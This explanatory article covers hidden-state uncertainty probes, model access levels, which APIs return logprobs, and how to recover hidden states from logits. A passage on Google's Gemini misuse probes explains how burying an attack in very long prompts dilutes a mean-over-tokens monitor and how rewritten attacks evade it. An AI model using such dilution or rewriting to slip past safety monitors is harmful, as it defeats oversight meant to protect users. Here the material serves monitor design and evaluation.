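# White-box access as a limit on who can use hidden-state uncertainty probes

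## What a hidden-state uncertainty probe reads and what access it needs

A hidden-state uncertainty probe is a small classifier that estimates whether a language model's answer is right. It uses the model's hidden states, which are the numbers the model computes between receiving a question and producing text. Large language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and a probe is one of several tools for telling them apart.

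Researchers mostly build probes on open-weight models, whose parameters (weights) anyone can download. The leading commercial models are closed, which means their developers keep the weights and everyone else uses the model through a product or an API, a programming interface that returns text and sometimes a few probabilities, but not the hidden states. A developer can therefore put a probe on its own closed model, but a hospital that relies on the model or an auditor who wants to check it cannot. It is unclear how much these outsiders lose, because they have other ways of estimating uncertainty and a probe needs less access than the usual label, "white-box", suggests.

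### How a prompt becomes hidden states and then text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open-weight model family from Meta, represents each token of a prompt as a vector of 4,096 numbers and passes those vectors through 32 layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, a small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately, and the layer adds the results to the vector it received. The vector a layer outputs for a token is called a hidden state, or activation. Each token has 32 hidden states, totaling 131,072 numbers, so a 100-token prompt produces about 13 million. No one can look up what each number means, but at the end of "What is the capital of France?" the hidden states must contain whatever leads the model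 to "Paris".

Words come in only at the last step. The model multiplies the final layer's hidden state, at the last token, by a large matrix with one row for every item in the vocabulary. That gives 128,000 scores, the logits. The softmax function turns logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The logarithm of a token's probability is its log-probability, or logprob, which is −0.41 for the first token. A decoding rule then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. The model appends that token to the text and runs the computation again for the next one.

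The finished text shows only which token was chosen at each step. "Paris" looks the same whether its probability was 0.67 or 0.99.

### Training a probe

The builder of a probe starts with a stack of questions whose answers are on file. They put each question to the target model (the model whose answers the probe will judge), grade the reply as right (1) or wrong (0), and save one hidden state from the run, at a chosen token and a chosen layer. The choice of token decides what the probe can do. The vector at the last token of the question exists before the model has written anything, so a probe on it forecasts whether the model is about to get the question right. The vector at the end of the answer also reflects what the model wrote. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, train both kinds, and in both the probe is a single linear layer:

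$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Here $h$ is the saved hidden state, $w$ is a list of coefficients of the same length, $b$ is a single number, and $\sigma$ (the sigmoid) maps any score to a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose hidden states had three numbers instead of thousands, with $h = (0.8, -0.5, 1.2)$, $w = (1.0, 0.4, -0.5)$ and $b = 0.3$. The score is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.3, and $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.57, so the probe estimates a 57% chance that this answer is right.

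Fitting the probe means finding a $w$ and $b$ that make such numbers high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The usual penalty is binary cross-entropy, which is $-\log p$ if the answer was right and $-\log(1-p)$ if it was wrong. If the answer in the toy case was wrong, the penalty is 0.85. Its gradient with respect to $w$ is $(p - y)h$, where $y$ is the grade, which here equals 0.57 times $h$. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves $w$ to (0.95, 0.43, −0.57) and $b$ to 0.24, which lowers the probe's output for the same hidden state from 0.57 to 0.53. Training repeats such steps over many graded answers.

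The same recipe works at real scale. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, $w$ has 4,096 entries, and $b$ brings the probe to 4,097 parameters. That is tiny compared with the model, but about twice the number of examples in a training set of perhaps 2,000 answers. With more coefficients than examples, a linear classifier can usually fit its training set perfectly, including the noise. Builders therefore penalize large coefficients, and only the score on questions kept out of the training set is worth reporting.

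There are two different things to score. AUROC measures ranking: it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. If the right answers scored 0.9 and 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four possible pairs are in the correct order and the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Calibration asks whether the numbers mean what they appear to mean, so that about 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 are in fact right. The common summary is expected calibration error (ECE), which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write as

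$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

One sorts the $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by score, takes the gap between accuracy and average score in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. The result depends on the choice of bins.

A probe can be well calibrated but rank answers poorly, or the reverse. If a model is right 70% of the time on a test, a probe that scores every answer 0.7 has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, so it is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Halving every score from a well-calibrated probe leaves its AUROC unchanged but makes the scores too low. Good ranking is enough for sending the most doubtful tenth of answers to a human reviewer, but deciding whether a 5% risk of error is acceptable also requires calibration.

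The training set has to include questions the target model gets wrong, because otherwise the probe has no examples of hidden states that accompany errors. These mistakes are getting harder to collect because, as Hager and colleagues point out, hard, unseen questions are becoming scarce and expensive. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost around $120,000 to construct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a 2,500-question test designed to stay difficult, leading models' accuracy rose from below 10% to over 60% within a year of the test's release.

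### Semantic entropy probes

Grading answers requires a reference answer for each question. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Semantic Entropy Probes* by training the probe to predict the semantic entropy of the model's answers instead.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question several times with random decoding. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all count as the same answer. If the model returns Naples, Rome and Berlin instead, it is probably guessing. To compute the measure, one samples ten answers and groups them, putting two together when a second language model judges that each implies the other. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the entropy is $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. Seven answers for Paris, two for Rome and one for Berlin give 0.80. The entropy is 0 when all ten answers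 have the same meaning and reaches its maximum, 2.30, when all ten differ. This discrete version needs only text, so anyone can compute it for a closed model, but it requires generating ten extra answers per question.

Kossen and colleagues use those ten answers only for training. For each training question, they have the model write one answer by always taking the likeliest token, and store the hidden states. Then they sample ten more answers and compute the entropy. They split the entropies into "high" and "low" at the threshold that keeps the values in each group as close as possible to the group's mean. They then train a logistic regression, the same $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ as above, to predict this label from the hidden state. They used 2,000 training examples for short answers and 1,000 for sentence-length ones. Running the 70-billion-parameter Llamas to collect hidden states took two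 high-end GPUs, but an ordinary processor was enough to fit the probe.

Once trained, the probe needs no further sampling. A single forward pass, which is one run of the prompt through the model's layers, produces the hidden state at the last token of the question. The probe takes a weighted sum of that state's values to make its prediction before the model generates any text. It can also use the hidden state at the end of the answer, which requires generating only the one answer the user already wanted.

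One vector can stand in for ten samples because all ten start from the same computation on the same prompt, and how much they will differ depends on probabilities that the model's weights and the prompt already fix. It is an open question whether that information is present early, in a form that a linear classifier can pick up. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this in some cases. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning but is right only 60% of the time on such questions. Shifting some probability away from that meaning would lower its training loss, and training should find such an easy gain. To make the shift, the model has to adjust the probabilities for its first token, so some estimate of what its answer will mean must be available before the answer starts. Some parts of this argument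 have been proved, and others are conjecture.

Across several models and four question sets, the probes of Kossen and colleagues separated high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 when they used the vector near the end of the answer. They did slightly worse with the vector from the end of the question. In one check, the researchers added to each question a passage containing its answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's output fell too, although its training had included no questions with passages.

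Some of the high scores are suspect. On BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, the probe for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did very well even from early layers. Kossen and colleagues traced this to the dataset's many yes-or-no questions, which have few possible answers and low entropy, so a probe that detected only the question type would also score well.

A semantic entropy probe will also miss some errors however much training data it has. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy is zero, and even a perfect probe would pass the answer as safe. A probe trained on grades might catch this error. In practice, the two kinds of probe performed about equally on data like their training data. On question sets that neither had seen, semantic entropy probes did better by 0.02 to 0.11 AUROC, depending on the model. The researchers suspect that a probe trained on grades picks up features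 peculiar to its training set, such as a topic the model is weak on. Sampling ten answers still detected errors better than either probe, so the argument for probing here is that it takes less compute.

### Why not just use the output probabilities?

The obvious alternative to a probe is the model's own probabilities, and probes attract interest partly because later training can make those probabilities less well calibrated. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then adjust it with human preference judgements, often through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the two stages on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test in 57 subjects. The base model was highly calibrated, and the caption to the second plot reads "The post-training hurts calibration significantly." That result covers one old model and one question format, but Nakkiran and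 colleagues found a similar pattern on open questions in models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Only base models that answered with a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated, and instruction-tuned versions lost that calibration. There is little evidence on current commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. Further training can sometimes repair the damage. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning restored well-calibrated confidence in a small Qwen model, but only someone who can retrain the model has that option. A probe leaves the model unchanged and is calibrated on graded answers collected after the tuning. The GPT-4 plots show poor calibration, but poorly calibrated probabilities may still rank answers well, and anyone who has the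 probabilities and some graded answers can fit a correction curve. Hidden states are therefore worth using only if they rank answers better than the corrected probabilities do.

### What kind of access is that?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access to a model as the ability to send inputs and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as input embeddings, activations and sampling probabilities. White-box access is full access, including the weights, gradients and the freedom to fine-tune. "De facto white-box" access falls just short of this, because an outsider can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters.

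Other papers draw the lines between access levels differently, and they disagree about where hidden states belong. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts anything beyond the generated text as white-box, including token probabilities, so by its definition an API user who receives five logprobs has used a white-box method. The survey also classifies semantic entropy as white-box, although the discrete version needs only text. Casper and colleagues are not quite consistent. Their definitions put activations under grey-box access, but their summary table treats techniques that need weights or activations as impossible with that access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) divides access into a series of levels. The lowest is the output, the next is logits or logprobs, and the third is the last layer's hidden states. Each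 further level adds one earlier layer, back to the first.

A ladder of access levels describes what probes need better because it separates access to activations from access to weights. If grey-box access means some internal signals without the weights, and white-box access means the weights and all activations, then a hidden-state uncertainty probe is a grey-box tool, though people often classify it as white-box.

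Neither the training gradient $(p - y)h$ nor the formula the finished probe uses to score a new answer, $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, contains the target model's weights. The gradient contains only the probe's output, the grade and the hidden state. Ou and colleagues list semantic entropy probes under "fine-tuning", apparently because their category covers any method that trains an added component, but the target model itself does not change. Someone must hold the target model's weights, since only that model can compute its own hidden states, but this can be the developer. If the developer's server returned the right vector with each answer, an outsider could do everything else. For a model the size of the small Llama, the vector would have 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, or about 8 kilobytes per answer.

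An outsider needs continuing access to use a probe. They could train one on a one-off release of hidden states for 2,000 questions, but they couldn't apply it to new answers, because each answer needs its own hidden state from the same version of the model. Hager and colleagues note that internal representations vary with training. After an update, the old coefficients may therefore no longer fit, and the outsider would have to test the probe again and perhaps retrain it.

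Access also has to cover the right layers, which nobody knows in advance. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Kossen and colleagues got their best results from layers 28 to 32 with semantic entropy and from layers 18 to 22 with graded answers. For their main comparisons they joined five neighbouring layers, which on that model gives 20,480 numbers per answer. An interface that returned only the final layer would have suited the semantic entropy probe much better than the one based on graded answers.

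Some ways of building a probe require access to the model's weights. Hager and colleagues deal with the shortage of hard questions by damaging a copy of the model, either by switching off random parts of its attention layers while it runs or by training it to forget easy material. The damaged copy is less certain about easy questions, so they can train a probe on its hidden states and apply it to the intact original. On hard questions, this gave better-calibrated estimates than a probe trained on the original model's correct answers to easy questions. Someone who receives only activations cannot make the damaged copy and has to find questions that the model gets wrong.

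## Which interfaces return internal signals, and who can run a probe today

To run a probe on a closed model, an outsider would need the API to return the hidden state in one extra field, which none of the leading developers offers. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main interfaces, lists what a developer can request and what the API returns: the text, the reason the model stopped, token counts and, for some models, logprobs. OpenAI and Google also sell embeddings, which are vectors computed from a text, but separate models produce them, so they can't replace the chat model's hidden states.

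*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sorts research goals by the access they require. It concludes that closed models cannot support research on a model's internal mechanisms. Open-weight models sometimes can, though some questions also require the training data or code. It also notes that most methods of estimating confidence need at least the output probabilities, which have become harder to get.

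### How many endpoints return logprobs

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest count of endpoints that return logprobs. The researchers used OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to more than 60 API providers. An endpoint there is one model at one provider, so a popular open-weight model appears several times. They sent the one-letter prompt "x" to all 813 listed endpoints and asked for a single token. They got a correct response from 710, and many of the failures were rate limits. When they repeated the request to those 710 and also asked for logprobs, only 164 (23%) returned them.

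Fireworks AI and Microsoft's Azure returned logprobs for the top 5 tokens, xAI for the top 8, and the other providers for the top 20. The 164 endpoints that returned logprobs included every available xAI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, and open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families. The count weights rarely used and busy endpoints equally, so it doesn't measure what share of users could get logprobs. Many of the other 546 endpoints probably served open-weight models too. Their hosts could have returned logprobs, since the model computes them anyway.

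Ozelim and Zenil ran into the same limit in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (August 2026). Their benchmark compares a model's probabilities with a mathematically exact reference. Of 105 serving configurations, ranging from small open models to frontier systems, 46 (44%) exposed the distributions they needed. They chose their own models, so this figure doesn't show that access has improved since the OpenRouter test. They also left one of their three task types out of the scoring because it required the model's probabilities over a list of candidates supplied by the user, which current interfaces do not return cleanly.

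Even a few logprobs can show whether a provider has changed a model, and so whether a trained probe needs retesting. Chauvin and colleagues built their method around this use. They send "x" repeatedly and record the logprobs of the candidates for the first token. The values fluctuate between identical requests, partly because servers process different users' requests in the same batch, so the researchers average them over each period and compute

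$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of different tokens seen, and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average logprobs of token $i$ in the first and second periods. If three tokens averaged −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in one period and −0.5, −1.5 and −2.4 in the next, $S$ would be 0.3. A user can judge whether that is large by shuffling the samples between the two periods many times and counting how often the shuffled samples give a gap at least as big. In tests on small open-weight models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year.

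The researchers then monitored 189 live endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Open-weight models made up most of the sample, but they were also flagged more often, at about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year compared with 0.3 for closed models, if everything hosted by OpenAI, xAI and Azure is counted as closed. No provider confirmed a change. Two said they could not share details, and one of them, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly. A customer who chooses an open-weight model for its stability may not get that stability when someone else hosts the model.

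### Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

Google announced logprobs for Gemini on its cloud platform, Vertex AI, on 16 July 2025. In the launch post, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, Google engineer Dong (2025) wrote that developers could see up to 20 alternatives for each token. In the post's example, Gemini classifies the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as "Neutral" with a logprob of −0.0214, which is a probability of 98%. "Positive" gets 0.8% and "Negative" 0.4%. Dong suggested sending a case to a human when the top two options are close, or accepting only labels above a probability threshold such as 90%. People would use an uncertainty probe for the same things.

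Google stopped returning logprobs in its Gemini 3 generation. A table in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), a September 2026 paper from Cisco, shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro returns logprobs and Gemini 3.0 Pro, released in November 2025, does not. Elsewhere the paper dates the withdrawal to Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026. Later in 2026 a developer, J_Kvt, asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug or a decision, and whether logprobs would return (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). They still worked with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Someone, apparently from Google staff, replied that this is "currently WAI" (working as intended) and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models", but gave no reason and did not say whether they would return.

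Anthropic has no such history, because according to Hsiao no Claude model has ever returned logprobs.

Some of OpenAI's GPT-5 models have returned the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." But GPT-5.1 and several later models do return logprobs when reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers, is "none" and the model answers directly.

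Developers worked much of this out by trial and error. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user tested four models and found that all of them returned the logprob of the chosen token. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 produced a server error when asked for two or more. Another user's later request for 20 alternatives worked on GPT-5.4 with reasoning effort set to "none", but failed on GPT-5.4 mini. Hsiao gives the maximum for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 as five, down from 20 for GPT-4.1.

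Other features can also interfere. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another thread on that forum, a developer wanted to use logprobs as a confidence signal for classification labels but got an empty list whenever the model had to answer in a fixed format. Dong's restaurant example for Gemini, however, used logprobs with that kind of format.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove every logprob parameter from a request unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support "none", so they return no logprobs. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra do support it, which implies that they return logprobs at that setting, though OpenAI does not say so outright.

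The newest models came out after that rule. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as OpenAI's frontier model. According to TrustList's software directory listing, *GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI released the model on 17 November 2026, and the API rejects requests that set reasoning effort to "none". If the GPT-6 rule still holds, Astra returns no logprobs at any setting. The same may be true of GPT-6.2 Sol, since GPT-6.1 Sol already lacked the "none" setting, but that is a guess.

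| Model | Released | Logprobs | Most alternatives per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | 20 |
| o1 | December 2024 | No | |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | December 2025 and March 2026 | Depends on settings | 5 (Hsiao); one user got 20 on GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | 2026 | Apparently, at reasoning effort "none" | |
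| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 2026 | No | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro | November 2025 and February 2026 | No | |
| All Claude models | | No | |

The models that still offer logprobs do so with reasoning set to "none", the mode where customers need them least. Someone who pays for a reasoning model usually wants it to reason, and its answer after reasoning may differ from the immediate answer that the logprobs describe. An auditor could use these logprobs to study the model without reasoning, but they would be a poor guide to the reliability of the product that most customers use.

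Hsiao thinks the loss of logprobs matters less than it used to, at least when models judge other text, for example whether a summary is faithful to its source. The paper compares logprob-based scores with verbalized confidence, the confidence a model states when asked. Hsiao's prompts warn the model that it has been overconfident and make it argue both sides before it decides. On nine faithfulness tasks, these prompts cut a version of expected calibration error from 9.1% to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 13.1% to 11.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT models were the only family where Hsiao could still compare the two signals across releases. There, stated confidence overtook logprobs in the GPT-5 generation because its quality depended less on how subjective the task was. That comparison used ratings of summaries and left out tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding,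 so it doesn't show that stated confidence can replace logprobs, let alone a probe, for judging whether a model's own answer is right.

### Developers can run probes cheaply

Google no longer returns logprobs from its newest models, but it runs its own probes on Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained on hidden states from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

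The main attraction of probes is their low cost. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read every request, which can double the bill if that model is comparably capable. A probe reuses hidden states that the first model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues' best probes made about as many errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Flash, the error rate was lower than with either one alone. Kramár and colleagues also report a combination that made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

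The hard part was keeping the probes accurate on inputs unlike their training data, above all very long prompts. The simplest probe scores every token and takes the mean:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the hidden state at token $j$ and $n$ is the number of tokens. Suppose each token of an attack scores 3 and every other token scores −1. A prompt with 100 attack tokens and 100 ordinary ones averages 1, and the probe flags it. If the same 100 attack tokens sit inside 900,000 tokens of ordinary computer code, the average is almost exactly −1 and the attack passes unnoticed.

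In the tests, the mean probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones, because averaging over a long prompt dilutes the signal from the attack. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, did little better on long prompts. Using only the highest-scoring token avoids this dilution, but a long prompt contains more harmless tokens that could score high, and one probe of this kind flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. For further tests, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that takes a weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of those averages.

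| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Ten-token windows (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

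Training on long prompts also works, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The long prompts had up to a million tokens, and their hidden states would not all fit in the accelerators' memory. Even for a model as small as the 8-billion-parameter Llama, one layer's hidden states for a million-token prompt would take up about 8 gigabytes. The selected probe did nearly as well when trained only on short prompts. The probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to hide their purpose.

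All of this concerns detecting misuse, which needs different labels from detecting uncertainty. An expert can label a prompt as an attack once, and the label stays valid for every later model. A new model version may answer the same question differently, so the builder of an uncertainty probe has to collect new grades for each version. Kossen and colleagues' uncertainty probes read the hidden state at a chosen token, so averaging over a long prompt would not dilute their signal in the same way, but their accuracy also depended on how closely new questions resembled the training set. The engineering used for Gemini does carry over. A developer can read hidden states from a frontier model in production, at the scale of a consumer product, for very little money.

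### Running a probe on an open-weight model

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware has the same access as a developer and controls when the model is updated. As Michaelov and colleagues note, a downloaded model is a fixed version, so a probe trained on it keeps receiving the same kind of hidden states until the owner changes something.

The main cost is the hardware to run the model, and the probe adds almost nothing. Weights usually take two bytes per parameter, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 gigabytes of memory and fits on one good graphics card. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 gigabytes, or two 80-gigabyte data-center cards. The largest open model in Ozelim and Zenil's tests has 675 billion parameters, so it needs 1,350 gigabytes, or 17 such cards, before counting the memory each conversation uses. Storing the weights at one byte per parameter halves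 the memory needed for them, but it also changes the hidden states slightly, so the builder should train the probe on the compressed version.

At an illustrative rent of $3 an hour per card, two cards running all year cost about $53,000 and 17 cost about $450,000. A hospital could plausibly pay the first sum, but the second makes sense only for an organization with heavy use. Research is cheaper because collecting hidden states for a few thousand questions requires renting the cards for only hours or days. Anyone who wants a probe score on every answer has to keep the model running.

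Software can be an obstacle too. Research libraries such as Hugging Face's Transformers return the hidden states of every layer if the user sets one option, but they are slow with many users. Organizations therefore tend to run models on serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang, which are faster partly because they keep only the intermediate results they need. SGLang has an option to return hidden states with the generated text. Support in vLLM has varied between versions, and a team may have to write some of its own code. Before choosing an engine, the team should check which layers it returns, since the final layer alone may not be enough for a probe trained on graded answers.

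### Customers of hosted open-weight models

Many organizations use open-weight models through a paid host such as Fireworks AI or Nebius AI, which returns text and, at some endpoints, logprobs. For running a probe, this access is barely better than access to a closed model, even though the weights are public.

A customer of a hosted open-weight model can still get hidden states by copying the question and the host's answer into their own copy of the model and running the finished text through it once. This produces hidden states for every token and is much quicker than generating the answer token by token. The customer still needs enough memory to hold the model, but can process answers in batches overnight on rented GPUs. The method assumes that the host is serving the same model in the same form. Chauvin and colleagues reported 34 suspected changes to open-weight models, which is a reason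 to check that assumption regularly, at least where the endpoint returns logprobs.

University groups without their own cluster can also train and test probes on the National Deep Inference Fabric, which hosts large open-weight models and lets researchers read and modify their hidden states remotely. The project is led from Northeastern University with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Because it is a research service, a hospital could not build a clinical product on it. It also does not host closed models such as Claude or GPT-6.

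### Why providers withhold signals, and what they run themselves

Testing an endpoint shows whether it returns a signal, but only the provider can explain why one is missing. Google's forum reply confirmed that the missing logprobs were intentional but gave no reason. Providers may withhold logprobs for security, because attackers have used them to extract proprietary details of a model. They may also do so for competitive reasons, or to avoid supporting a feature that few customers use. The evidence doesn't favor any of these explanations, and different providers may have different reasons.

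It is also unclear what developers do with the hidden states they keep. OpenAI has said that classifiers for cyber and biology misuse run while GPT-5.6 is writing, but its guide to the model does not say whether they read the text or the hidden states. Google's published probes are meant to detect attacks. Either company could also be using an uncertainty probe, or could have tried one and dropped it, and no test of the public API would reveal that.

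Michaelov and colleagues point out that a closed product may also contain more than one model, along with hidden instructions and filters. If a response from such a product includes a statement of uncertainty, that statement could come from the model itself, from an instruction to be cautious on medical questions, or from a probe.

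## What output probabilities reveal about hidden states

A language model computes its output probabilities directly from its last hidden state, so anyone who received the probability of every token could train a last-layer probe without access to the activations. The APIs that still return logprobs give at most 20 at each position, far too few to train such a probe. Providers' security and commercial reasons for that limit apply much less to returning an uncertainty score than to returning logits or activations.

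### From logits back to the last hidden state

Before a model turns the final layer's output into logits, it normalizes that output, which in most current designs means rescaling the vector to a standard length. If $h$ is the result and $W$ is the matrix with one row per vocabulary token, the logits are

$$z = W h$$

Each logit is a weighted sum of the entries of $h$. In Llama 3.1 8B, $h$ has 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the logits amount to 128,256 equations in 4,096 unknowns. If $W$ has full column rank, meaning that no column is a combination of the others, those equations have exactly one solution:

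$$h = W^{+} z, \qquad W^{+} = (W^\top W)^{-1} W^\top$$

Putting this into the formula for a linear probe gives

$$w \cdot h + b = u \cdot z + b, \qquad u = (W^{+})^\top w$$

Thus, for every linear probe on $h$, there is a probe on the logits that computes the same score. The builder can fit $u$ to graded answers, just as they would fit $w$, without knowing $W$.

APIs return logprobs rather than logits. The softmax subtracts the same constant, $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, from every logit, and the constant changes from prompt to prompt. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, remove it by subtracting the average logprob from each entry. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, subtract the logprob of one reference token instead:

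$$\log p_i - \log p_j = z_i - z_j = (W_i - W_j) \cdot h$$

The constant cancels, and the result is still linear in $h$. This loses only a direction in $h$ that would raise all the logits equally, if the model has one.

Suppose the hidden state is $h = (2, 1)$ and a three-token vocabulary has the unembedding rows $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. The logits are 2, 1 and −1, and the logprobs are about −0.35, −1.35 and −3.35. Subtracting the third logprob from the other two gives 3 and 2. A probe on the hidden state with $w = (0.5, -0.4)$ and $b = 0$ gives 0.5 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.6. An equivalent probe on the two differences, with coefficients 0.4 and −0.3, gives 0.4 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The two probes agree for every other $h$ as well.

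The full-rank assumption seems safe for large models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, counted the independent dimensions in the outputs of six open-weight models. For five models, the count matched the published hidden size or differed from it by one. The exception was GPT-2 Small, an old model that uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

The list of logprobs doesn't have to be complete, either. Nazir and colleagues show that one more logprob than the hidden size is enough in principle, which is 4,097 for the small Llama. In practice, they used a random but fixed set of tokens and took about a hundred more logprobs than this minimum, because some tokens have nearly redundant rows in $W$.

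The probe on logits and the probe on activations are mathematically equivalent, but training would not produce two probes that match exactly. The usual penalty on large coefficients acts differently with 128,256 logits than with 4,096 activations. Normalization also discards the length of the final layer's output, which a probe on the unnormalized vector could use.

### What a top-20 list leaves out

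Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that has provided complete output distributions since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, two early commercial models.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a top-20 list gives logprobs for 20 of 128,256 tokens. Those 20 logprobs give 19 independent differences between logits, so an outsider has 19 linear equations for 4,096 unknowns, which leaves at least 4,077 dimensions of the hidden state undetermined. The 20 tokens also change with the question. One list may contain European capitals and the next digits, so a probe with a coefficient for "Paris" has no input for it on most questions.

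The loss looks smaller if one considers only probability. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) work out what a user cannot determine from a truncated list of token probabilities. If the listed probabilities add up to 0.82, the missing tokens share the remaining 0.18. The user cannot tell how it is divided, except that no missing token is more likely than the last one listed. In a small Qwen model that the researchers had trained on mathematics, the tokens outside the top 20 had an average combined probability of 0.176.

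For a probe, the number of tokens in the list matters more than how much of the probability they cover. Each token's logit gives an equation for $h$, and the equation from a token with a probability of one in a billion is as useful as any other. A list could therefore cover 99.9% of the probability and still leave nearly all of the hidden state undetermined.

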